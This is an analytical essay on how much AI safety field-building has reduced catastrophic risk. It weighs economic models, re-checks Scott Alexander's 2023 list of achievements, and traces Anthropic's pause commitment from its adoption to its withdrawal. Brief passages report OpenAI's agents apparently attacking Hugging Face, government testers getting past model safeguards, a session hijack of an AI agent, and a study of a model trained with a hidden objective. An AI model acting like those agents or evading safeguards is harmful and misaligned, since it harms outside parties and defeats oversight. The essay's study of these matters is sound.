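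Ord's one-in-three estimate doesn't show how much risk past work has removed. It assumes business as usual, by which he and his interviewers mean that people continue roughly what they are doing now, not that they do nothing. The estimate therefore includes the effect of safety work up to 2020 and of similar efforts afterwards. It also covers pandemics, nuclear war and every other danger he considers, so it doesn't give a separate figure for AI.

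A risk estimate that includes everyone else's expected work is the right baseline for one extra researcher, who adds to that work, but not for the field as a whole. If the risk is 25% after allowing for 15,000 researcher-years, and each doubling of research lowers the risk by 7% of its current value, then working backwards to the field's first researcher-year gives a risk of 68% without the research. On that estimate, the field removes 43 percentage points. Working back only to the hundredth researcher-year gives 42%, so the field removes 17 points. The estimate of the field's total effect therefore depends on the starting point, which the 7% rule doesn't specify.

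### Spending that lowers a future risk directly

Economists can avoid counting researchers by connecting money to risk in a single step. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, imagines one danger at the end of a period of, say, 10 years. People choose how much of their income to consume and how much to spend on making the danger smaller. The risk is

> risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

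Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, N is the number of people, x is how much each person spends, and α sets how effective the spending is. In the main case, δ₀ is 1%, φ is 50%, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk.

Even when money is this ineffective, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for 10 years. By his formula, that would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. The spending is worthwhile because US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. He gives no weight to future generations in this case.

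He also tried 10 million combinations of parameters. The best amount to spend was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. In the main case, the best amount falls to zero if money is a fifth as effective. An economist who accepts the value of a life and the 1% risk therefore still needs to know how much money reduces the risk, which the student had to guess.

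The two guesses differ by a factor of thousands about the effect of a typical grant, but by less than a factor of three about a sum far larger than anyone will spend. US GDP is roughly $29 trillion, so in Jones's main case the first $1 million lowers the risk by about 0.00000001 points. If the 7% rule is applied to money instead of researchers, with the same 1% risk and $1 billion already spent, the next $1 million lowers the risk by about 0.0001 points, almost 9,000 times as much. For a whole year's GDP, the 7% rule removes 66% of the risk and Jones's formula removes 25%. Jones chose his formula to study national budgets, and it would be a mistake to use it to judge a training course.

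In the model, spending lowers the risk at the end of the period without any further decisions by students, employers or AI companies. Any chance that a company ignores the research must therefore already be included in α. Money spent in the first year also lowers the risk exactly as much as money spent in the last. A donor who funded the hypothetical programme in year 9 would get full credit, even though its recruits would start work a year after the danger had come.

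The model leaves out the decisions people make after field-building is funded. A reader who took it literally could therefore count the funding as risk reduction on the day it is paid, but the omission isn't evidence that those later decisions don't matter.

### Safety knowledge as a stock

Gan models safety research as a stock of knowledge that grows while people work and protects against every danger that comes later. The setting is an AI company that divides its computing power between making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. At each moment, the danger is

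> hazard = (danger at this level of capability + danger from gaining capability) × e^(−S)

where the hazard is the monthly chance of losing control of the AI and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A month of safety research at the starting level adds 0.086 to S and so lowers every later hazard by about 8%. Eight months of it cut the hazard in half. Early research is worth more than late research because it protects against more of what follows.

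When 5% of computing power goes to safety, the model gives a 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety, particularly early on, lowers this to 51%. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the same kind of policy lowers it to 14%. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and describes the results as consequences of such judgements, not as estimates.

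The stock is zero when the 18 months begin, so the model doesn't separately count anything the field learned earlier. The 75% presumably already reflects that knowledge, which is Ord's baseline problem again. Suppose additional field-building in earlier years had raised the initial stock to 0.1, slightly more than a month of the company's own safety research. The chance of catastrophe would fall by 3.5 points if it started at 75% (to 71.5%), but by 2.1 points if it started at 25% (to 22.9%).

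A stock describes field-building better than Jones's formula does. A course adds nothing to S until its students have learned something useful, but after that their knowledge would help whenever the danger came. So the size of the stock on a given day resembles the realised reduction.

The resemblance fails when somebody has to use the knowledge. In the model, a regulator sets the division of computing power and can enforce it, the company has no aims of its own, and new knowledge lowers the hazard immediately. If a real company ignores a published technique, the stock of knowledge grows but the hazard does not fall. The main version also assumes that knowledge never goes out of date, although Gan tests versions in which it does, and others in which safety work also makes AI more capable.

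Accounting for the missing decisions takes more than multiplying by a probability of adoption. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match a judgement that a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. That judgement already includes an assumption about whether the company would use what it learned during the pause. Multiplying by an 80% chance of adoption would discount the research twice, unless the original judgement assumed that adoption was certain.

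## A 2023 list of achievements, checked three years later

In late November 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander listed what effective altruism had achieved in about 10 years, including 11 achievements in AI. Several were promises or positions whose value depended on what other people did next. Three years later, the results show how often those people followed through.

Alexander published the list in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI's board had just fired and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and critics were saying that effective altruists had never done anything except cause scandals. Alexander was answering those critics, so he did not try to estimate how much any entry reduced risk.

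### The 11 entries

Two entries are technical. Alexander credited the movement with reinforcement learning from human feedback and with other advances, including the foundations of interpretability and a version of the method that uses feedback from an AI. Another two are about persuasion. He wrote that the movement had founded the field of AI safety and won the support of prominent scientists and executives, and that 70% of US voters in a poll wanted reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority.

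Four entries concern companies. OpenAI had promised 20% of its resources to a team working on aligning future superintelligences. OpenAI and other developers had agreed to let ARC Evals, now called METR, test their models for dangerous behaviour. Effective altruists had held two seats on OpenAI's board and had helped found Anthropic. The last three entries concern governments: influence over AI policy in Washington and London, President Biden's executive order on AI, and Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce.

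Alexander counted an achievement if effective altruists had either paid for it or done the work. This is a generous rule, and he applied it unevenly. The animal welfare campaigns he listed had moved about 800 million chickens out of cages, but he claimed only 400 million because some of the organisations had no link to the movement. He made no similar deduction for AI. He claimed the whole human feedback method after noting that at least two of the original paper's six authors were effective altruists.

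Eli Lifland, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, criticised the AI entries in the comments on Pablo's EA Forum post linking to *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023). He objected that Alexander had barely compared the size of these achievements with each other or with possible harms, and that the feedback method, the board seats and Anthropic might each have made things worse. Lifland thought the movement had probably done more good than harm, but that the essay didn't show it.

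He also put the essay's main claim, 200,000 lives saved by global health charities, on the same scale as extinction risk. Counting only people alive today, it equals a fall in that risk of about

> 200,000 ÷ 8 billion = 0.0025 percentage points.

On this scale, the hypothetical training programme's expected risk reduction of 0.044 points would equal about 3.5 million lives saved. So even a small reduction in AI risk could outweigh everything else on Alexander's list, and a small increase could cancel out those other gains.

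### Influence or achievement

In another dispute in the comments, one commenter complained that much of the list amounted to effective altruists reaching positions of power. A second went through all 26 entries and found that this described only three, all in AI: the board seats, Anthropic and the influence over legislation. The first commenter then counted the AI entries again and found that it described eight of the 11.

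They disagreed about five entries: the founding of the field, OpenAI's promise, the agreement on testing, the executive order and the British taskforce. Both agreed that the technical advances and the poll were not gains in power.

The argument for eight is that none of the five had yet made an AI system safer. Governments had founded institutes and promised money but had passed hardly any legislation. The taskforce put people who worried about AI into government, where they might or might not do something useful. OpenAI's promise gave such people more resources inside a company. If these are gains in power, it also matters how the movement's members behave once they have power, and the fraud at FTX, a company run by one of the movement's largest donors, is relevant. A movement that counts its own influence as success can also keep reporting success while the danger grows.

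The second commenter replied that founding a field is different from holding a position in it. Karl Marx founded communism and persuaded many people, but he holds no position in it because he is dead. Effective altruists could likewise lose all their influence over AI safety and still have created the field. The scientists and executives had also endorsed the claim that AI is dangerous, not the movement that first promoted it. If the claim is true and few people believed it before, persuading others of it is an achievement even if the persuaders gain nothing.

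The first commenter thought the Marx comparison helped the other side, since someone who feared AI safety might go wrong as communism did would list its growth as a concern. The same commenter also doubted that people had endorsed only a claim, because many are persuaded by seeing who else has signed.

The count of eight is more useful for estimating how much risk has already been removed. Positions and new fields can reduce risk only if people later use them well. But the second commenter was right that some kinds of influence last longer than others. Someone who loses a board seat loses the influence that came with it, but a belief shared by hundreds of researchers persists when one of them loses a job.

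### What happened to the entries

| Claim in 2023 | Later decision it depended on | What happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would give 20% of its resources to a safety team | OpenAI had to hand over the computing power | OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, reportedly without ever giving it that share |
| Two seats on OpenAI's board | The directors had to keep their seats and use them well | Both directors had left before Alexander published |
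| Biden's executive order | The next president had to keep it | President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but a related testing institute survived |
| Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce | Ministers had to keep funding it, and companies had to give it access | It became a permanent institute, and developers have fixed weaknesses it found |
| Agreement to let ARC Evals test models | Companies had to keep giving access | The evaluator, now METR, still tests leading models |
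| Founding the field of AI safety | Recruits had to stay and employers had to hire them | Full-time staff grew from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025 |
| Human feedback and interpretability | Companies had to adopt the methods | Companies use both, but people dispute the net effect of the first |
| Helping to found Anthropic | Its leaders had to put safety first under competition | It became a leading developer, and people dispute whether that lowers risk |

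Alexander's entry on OpenAI's promise was broader than the promise itself. OpenAI had offered "20% of the compute we've secured to date", according to *Ilya Sutskever*, an index page of passages from Alexander's blog. This was a fixed amount, which OpenAI said it would provide over four years, and it would become a smaller share of the company's computing power as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 total would be about 2% of the total two years later.

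In the same passage, Alexander called the promise strong evidence that OpenAI really cared about alignment, because the resources were "more than would be worth spending on a posture". But OpenAI had not yet spent them. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

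The team did publish research on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI launched a $10 million grant programme for outside researchers. Leike went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic. An estimate of risk reduction today could include whatever that research has contributed, but not the computing power the team never received.

The list includes two seats on OpenAI's board. Coefficient Giving got one through a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, and Helen Toner later held it. Alexander didn't know how Tasha McCauley had got the other. Toner and McCauley joined two other directors in firing Altman on 17 November 2023. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and both women left the board.

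Alexander knew this when he wrote the entry, in which he joked that effective altruists "still apparently might have some seats". In a footnote, he looked for sympathisers on the new board and found one director who had said he believed in effective altruism but didn't seem worried about AI.

The seats gave the directors legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but the directors lacked the support among staff and investors to make the dismissal last. Anyone who counted the seats as protection in 2022 would have overestimated their value in a crisis. OpenAI later appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI safety, to its board, and he chairs a committee with authority to delay releases. The 2017 grant didn't secure that seat, so the grant shouldn't get credit for Kolter's appointment.

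Biden signed the executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the government when they trained models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations in total, and to share the results of their safety tests. The White House said in January 2024 that it had used emergency powers over industry to compel these reports. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

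The reporting duty therefore lasted about 15 months. If the critical period had come then, the duty would have helped by telling officials what companies were building, but it gives no protection now. The government's AI Safety Institute outlasted the order, although the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a narrower purpose. In 2025 its staff found a way for an attacker to take control of a ChatGPT agent's session, and OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. Abolishing an institute is harder than revoking an order, because the government would have to dismiss specialists it may want for other work.

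It is unclear how much of this effective altruists caused. Alexander wrote that they had "probably" helped with the order and that he had no inside knowledge. His related entry, on influence in Washington, relies on accusations in Politico. Much of that influence depended on who was in office, and it shrank when the administration changed.

### The British institute

The British government announced the taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when ministers said it would focus on crime and national security, not on bias or freedom of speech. Its main job is still testing the most capable models, despite the new name and a change of governing party.

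At a summit in Britain in November 2023, companies agreed to let governments test models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most of the leading companies had not done so. By the end of 2024, the British institute and its US counterpart had jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In December 2025, the British institute said it had tested more than 30 models. It had found a way around the safeguards of every system it examined, but doing so was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to get past the protections against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

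The institute may have contributed little to that improvement, since companies have their own reasons to strengthen safeguards. Developers' accounts of what they changed are better evidence. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in enforcement or new training for the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic said that the British and US testers had found a general method of evading its safeguards, and that it had restructured those safeguards instead of blocking the single attack.

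Developers changed these decisions because the institute existed, at least by their own accounts. Companies like to describe their relations with governments as productive, and someone else might have found the same weaknesses later. Fixing a safeguard against biological misuse also does little about a model that pursues its own goals. But the fixes are in use, so they count as realised reduction if they would make an attack harder today.

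It is harder to identify a government decision that changed because of the institute's findings. The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The institute has given ministers more expertise, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became the prime minister's adviser on AI in 2025. This adds to the kind of influence the two commenters were arguing about, but it will reduce risk only if ministers act on the advice.

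The institute also drew on earlier field-building. Leung had worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which trains policy researchers, before the government needed people with her experience. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, had worked on the proposal for supervising AI through debate, and now leads the alignment organisation Resolution. Without the field's help, a government could still have funded an institute in 2023, but it would have had far fewer candidates with years of experience on these problems.

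### Would companies have done it anyway?

A sceptic on the EA Forum raised this question in 2026, in reply to a writer who had dismissed AI risk after a 2015 conference but now thought the people he met there had been right. The sceptic accepted that they had been right about the speed of AI progress, but saw little evidence that they had changed its course.

The sceptic argued that companies would have paid for interpretability research anyway, because customers don't want a product nobody understands. Any company that wanted a reliable product would also have studied misbehaving models, as the nonprofit Redwood Research does. Films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had spread the idea of dangerous AI decades earlier, so governments and religious leaders might have become worried once chatbots improved, with or without a safety movement. Australia's government was planning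 an AI safety institute, but in its statements it mostly stressed deepfakes and jobs, which suggested it had other reasons.

Some replies defended the quality of interpretability research, which didn't answer the question about its cause. They cited an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Two of the successful teams used an interpretability tool called a sparse autoencoder, but the third, which was barred from using it, found the objective by searching the training data. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the value of access than for the value of interpretability. It also doesn't show who would have invented the tools otherwise.

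Another reply included a rough search of citations to recent papers, which put Anthropic and Google DeepMind ahead in interpretability, OpenAI some way behind, and other developers much further back. It listed these counts alongside a safety rating of the companies. If customers were the main reason for the research, companies with similar customers should do similar amounts of it, yet OpenAI is behind despite having more customers than almost anyone. This is some evidence of the safety movement's influence, although researchers also gather where good teams already exist, and the person who did the search expected disagreement about what to count.

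The history supports the same conclusion. Chris Olah, who helped found the field and coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", was already studying the inside of neural networks in 2015, years before companies had many paying customers for language models. Customer demand may explain some of the spending since 2023, but it can't easily explain the early work. Customers also want different things than safety researchers do. A bank might pay to know why a model rejected a loan, but have no reason to pay for a test that detects a hidden plan in a model far more capable than today's.

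The sceptic's case is stronger for public concern. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within five months Britain announced its taskforce. A government that saw AI improve so quickly would probably have set up some kind of body anyway. The safety movement more likely influenced what the body worked on and whom it could hire. The films are a weaker explanation, because they had been famous for decades without any government founding an institute.

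A more experienced participant conceded that any single example raises hard questions about cause, credit and possible harm, but argued that the movement had clearly improved the situation overall. It had produced more government institutes and independent evaluators, with better staff, and many of its members had taken lower-paid jobs to make that happen. The participant added that it was better to do this work early, even if others would have done some of it eventually. Another participant objected that these were all intermediate steps, and the sceptic had asked whether they reduced risk. The reply was that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one.

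That reply concedes more than it needs to. A safeguard can lower the risk before anyone attacks, so realised reduction doesn't require a prevented disaster. But the first part of the argument is sound, and it limits how much credit the movement should get. If companies would have begun serious interpretability research three years later without the movement, it should be credited only with what those three years added.

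The same rule has to apply to harm. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which made the risk famous in 2014, also partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. People on the forum have argued that early AI safety thinkers caused the race between companies to start sooner, and one suggested that the movement may have brought dangerous AI forward by a couple of years. Others replied that somebody with less interest in safety would have started the race anyway. Both views may be true, but a supporter who dismisses OpenAI's founding because "it would have happened anyway" has to apply the same test when claiming credit for interpretability.

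### What a ledger would have to reverse

Suppose a donor in November 2023 had counted the promise, the board seats, the order and the taskforce as risk already removed. Suppose also that each would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points while it worked as intended. This figure is invented, and is the same for all four only to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Entry | Booked in November 2023 (points) | Realised at the end of 2024 (points) | Realised in late 2026 (points) |
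|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Board seats | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Executive order | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| British taskforce and institute | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The donor would have to reverse three-quarters of the total. Counting the board seats was an error from the start, since the directors had already left. The donor would also have to remove the benefit counted for OpenAI's promise, because it never arrived.

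The order is different because it was in force for more than a year. A donor who had waited for companies to begin reporting before counting it would still have had to remove the entry when the order was revoked in January 2025. Unlike a vaccinated girl's immunity, a government order can be revoked, so realised reduction can fall as well as rise.

A donor who recorded expected reduction would have had a better estimate than the one in the first column. If the donor had given each of the three remaining entries a 50% chance of lasting until the critical period, the total in November 2023 would have been 0.15 points, not 0.4. By late 2026 it could be no higher than 0.1, even if the institute were certain to last. A drop of that size is compatible with a reasonable forecast, because some entries given a 50% chance will fail. But if nearly every revision across many such lists were downward,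 the forecasts would be too optimistic.

The founding of the field needs no such reversal, because the researchers and their work still exist. It would need an adjustment for people who would have entered the field anyway, and perhaps a large one for any part the field played in starting the race. Anthropic is the hardest entry to value. It has far more money and influence than in 2023, so its effect on the risk is probably larger too, but a donor who wasn't sure then whether it lowered or raised the risk would still be unsure now.

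## Anthropic's commitment to pause, from adoption to withdrawal

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind, and in February 2026 it withdrew most of that promise. People in AI safety had helped design the policy and spread it to other companies. Anyone who estimates the benefits of their work has to decide how much the promise was worth while it was in force and how much of that value remains.

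### The promise

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which resemble the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models that existed then. Level 3 covered any model that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model.

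Anthropic would test its models for the next level's dangerous abilities every three months, and every time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The tests had a safety margin, so a model that triggered one could grow about sixfold in effective compute before reaching the level of real concern. If a model triggered a test before Anthropic had the next level's security measures, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the danger was real, training would not resume until the measures were ready. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and decide whether to delete them.

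Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed itself an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. The board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who choose some of the directors.

### How the policy spread

Anthropic credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with originating this kind of policy. Paul Christiano worked on it there, as did Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy, which loosened the norm he had helped launch.

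Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so since 2023. The British government also recommended such policies. Anthropic replied in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it was adopting its own policy "unilaterally" and that the promise to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable part.

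Karnofsky (2026), however, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a substantial voluntary pause "was never a major part of the hope". He wanted the policies to push companies to work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks.

### What version 3.0 changed

| Version | When Anthropic would pause | When it could relax the rule |
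|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever a model outgrew the safety measures | In an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Whenever a model outgrew the safety measures | If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | If it is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model and can't show that the risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors can show this and it can't | Once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, in the first case |

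A "highly capable" model is one that could, for example, compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in previous years, which is close to that threshold. But if Anthropic reached it first, it wouldn't have to delay unless it also had clear evidence that no competitor would get there soon. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and the last of these versions, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

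Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing level 3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also added a public list of safety goals, on which it will grade itself, and a report every three to six months on the risks from its models. A report requires outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed significant parts from the public version.

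Anthropic's main stated reason is that the risk depends on every developer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism.

Anthropic had also found it hard to tell when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high, and a large laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Pausing on such evidence would probably not have persuaded other companies to join. The higher levels would also have required security that the research organisation RAND considers currently impossible, and that will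 probably need help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky adds that the old policy made honest risk assessment harder. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop. He felt enormous pressure to find that models were below the thresholds, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. This is a good argument against a promise that a company enforces on itself, but a weaker one if an outside body does the assessment.

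Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a costly and therefore credible warning, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits a high risk but still justifies release will get less attention. Karnofsky replies that in today's politics, pausing alone would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He thinks a company is more persuasive when it proposes a slowdown while it is ahead of its competitors. He accepts that a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, but doesn't think anyone can specify those circumstances well enough in advance to commit to pausing.

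### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Few of the critics think Anthropic should pause just because it once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to drop it, but he still wants the company held to account. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

The best-documented example is an exchange that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces at length in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A critic had complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Hubinger now says he was describing where the lines were and never claimed that Anthropic wouldn't move them. Habryka replied, in the LessWrong comments on *Responsible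 Scaling Policy v3*, that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever the condition is about to apply.

The published text partly supports both sides. Anthropic described a process for amending the policy, but it also put the promise to pause in bold type. A reader in 2023 would have expected amendments to change the details rather than remove the central rule. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

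People also disagree about who relied on the promise to pause. One commenter on LessWrong wrote that people had chosen careers because of it. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Another commenter pointed out that Karnofsky has a financial interest in the company through his marriage, which is a reason to check his account against other people's. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to agree with most of his reasoning.

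### What the promise was worth

Suppose that keeping the promise would have lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and that a donor in 2023 gave it a 30% chance of being kept. Both figures are invented. At signing,

> expected reduction = 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 points.

This assumes that Anthropic would never have paused without the promise. If it had a 5% chance of pausing anyway, the promise added only 25 percentage points to the chance of a pause and was worth 0.25 points. The realised reduction was zero throughout, because Anthropic had only said what it would decide later.

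The donor should have lowered the entry in October 2024, when Anthropic widened the exception, and removed it in February 2026. The narrower promise might justify a small new one. If Anthropic has a 10% chance of being clearly ahead when it matters, and a 30% chance of keeping its word in that case, the new entry is

> 0.1 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.03 points.

The original 30% may have been too high. Williams and Freund already thought an actual pause unlikely before the change. Karnofsky doesn't believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Hubinger, by contrast, had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force Anthropic to pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 its probability was about 0%.

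### Actualism and possibilism

Philosophers have long disagreed about how to judge an act whose value depends on a later choice. In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagine that an editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it, even though he could. Accepting would therefore turn out worse than declining and letting someone else do it.

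Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he could do. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, judge each option by what he would in fact do afterwards, so they think he should decline.

A possibilist can value Anthropic's promise at 1 point because Anthropic was able to keep it. An actualist values it by what Anthropic would actually do. Nobody knew that in 2023, so the actualist had to estimate the value, and the best estimate was 0.3 points.

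An estimate of risk should use 0.3 points, because it is a forecast and has to allow for people failing to do what they could. Suppose the risk is 10% and ten companies each make a promise like this one. Subtracting 1 point for each promise would bring the estimated risk to zero, even though on average seven of the ten companies would break their promises.

Possibilism is more useful for deciding whom to blame. Actualism seems to excuse Professor Procrastinate from a task because he is lazy, and a company could similarly excuse breaking a promise by saying it was never likely to keep it. But possibilists normally apply their view only to a person's own future choices. Under either view, a donor who paid for METR's work has to predict Anthropic's decision, because it is someone else's choice, and should therefore enter 0.3.

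Better enforcement could add up to 0.7 points, the gap between 0.3 and 1. Raising the chance of compliance from 30% to 60% would add 0.3 points, as much as the original promise. Setting aside money for a pause was a small step toward stronger enforcement. A law would have been a much larger step because it would have given somebody the power to secure the benefit, which accountants also look for before they record an asset.

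Professor Procrastinate does more harm by accepting and not writing than by declining, and the same may be true of a company that promises and then withdraws. If withdrawal raised the risk by 0.2 points, the expected reduction at signing would have been

> 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.16 points.

If the harm were more than about 0.43 points, it would have been better never to make the promise. The harm could come from people who joined Anthropic because of the promise and sped up AI development there. It could also come from lost trust, which Mowshowitz thinks will make later agreements between companies and governments harder to reach. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding any transparency in return. Nobody has measured these effects.

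### Safeguards and laws

Supporters of the policy can reply that most of its value lay outside the commitment to pause and survived the withdrawal. There is good evidence for this in the safeguards that Anthropic built. Karnofsky believes that the company wouldn't have made its models so hard to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons without something very much like the policy. Researchers prioritised the classifiers that block such requests largely because of the policy, and many departments had to cooperate to put them into use. Karnofsky has a stake in the matter, but he also says he is unsure whether the result justified the effort. Anthropic switched on these protections in May 2025 and has kept them, so any reduction in risk from them is already in effect.

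The policy also influenced legislation. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic says its policy and others like it helped inform these rules, and Williams and Freund independently describe such policies as a foundation for them. The rules closely resemble the policies, and Karnofsky's observation that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do offers a plausible explanation for the influence.

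It is less clear how much of this would have happened anyway. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its policy drew on proposals already emerging from governments in Britain, the EU and the United States, so the influence went both ways. Leading AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House two months before Anthropic published its policy. The policy probably affected the form of the laws more than whether governments passed any.

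The laws also don't replace the promise to pause. Karnofsky says that no government has come close to requiring a pause, or specific ambitious safeguards, under set conditions. A donor therefore can't reassign to legislation the 0.3 points estimated for a pause. The donor needs a separate estimate for the laws, limited to the policy's counterfactual effect. If a law lowers the risk by 0.2 points and would have had an 80% chance of passing in the same form without the policy, the policy gets credit for 0.04 points.

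### The pauses and pledges of 2026

OpenAI did pause some of its work in the summer of 2026. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, and that it had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. According to Axios, OpenAI said on 18 August that it had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, it later wrote in *Path to Astra*.

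The first of these pauses is the best evidence that the norm survived at another company. OpenAI's thresholds are part of the framework it adopted after Anthropic published its own, and the designers of these policies intended companies to stop work when a model may have crossed a threshold. But OpenAI had learned in July that its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which would have been a reason to stop work under any policy. The evidence for a causal link is therefore moderate for the pause on 7 August and weak for the others. All of the pauses lasted weeks, so they don't contradict Karnofsky's prediction that no company would slow down significantly.

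Anthropic also paused. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. It did so six months after withdrawing its general promise to pause, which suggests that there was always some chance of a pause without a promise. That chance lowers the value of the promise, as in the calculation that gave 0.25 points.

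In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI development. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's commitment is plausibly connected to its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR, which evaluates models, helped to create the policy, and Anthropic was already running trials of outside review when it published version 3.0. This evidence is only circumstantial, and the summer's incidents may explain the timing better.

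By November Anthropic had given METR's researchers substantial access, though the pledge may not have been the reason. Either company could still withdraw its pledge. A donor who thinks the earlier policy led to the pledges should multiply their value by the probability that the policy caused them and by the probability that the companies will still be keeping them when the critical period comes.

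## Independent evaluators and the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

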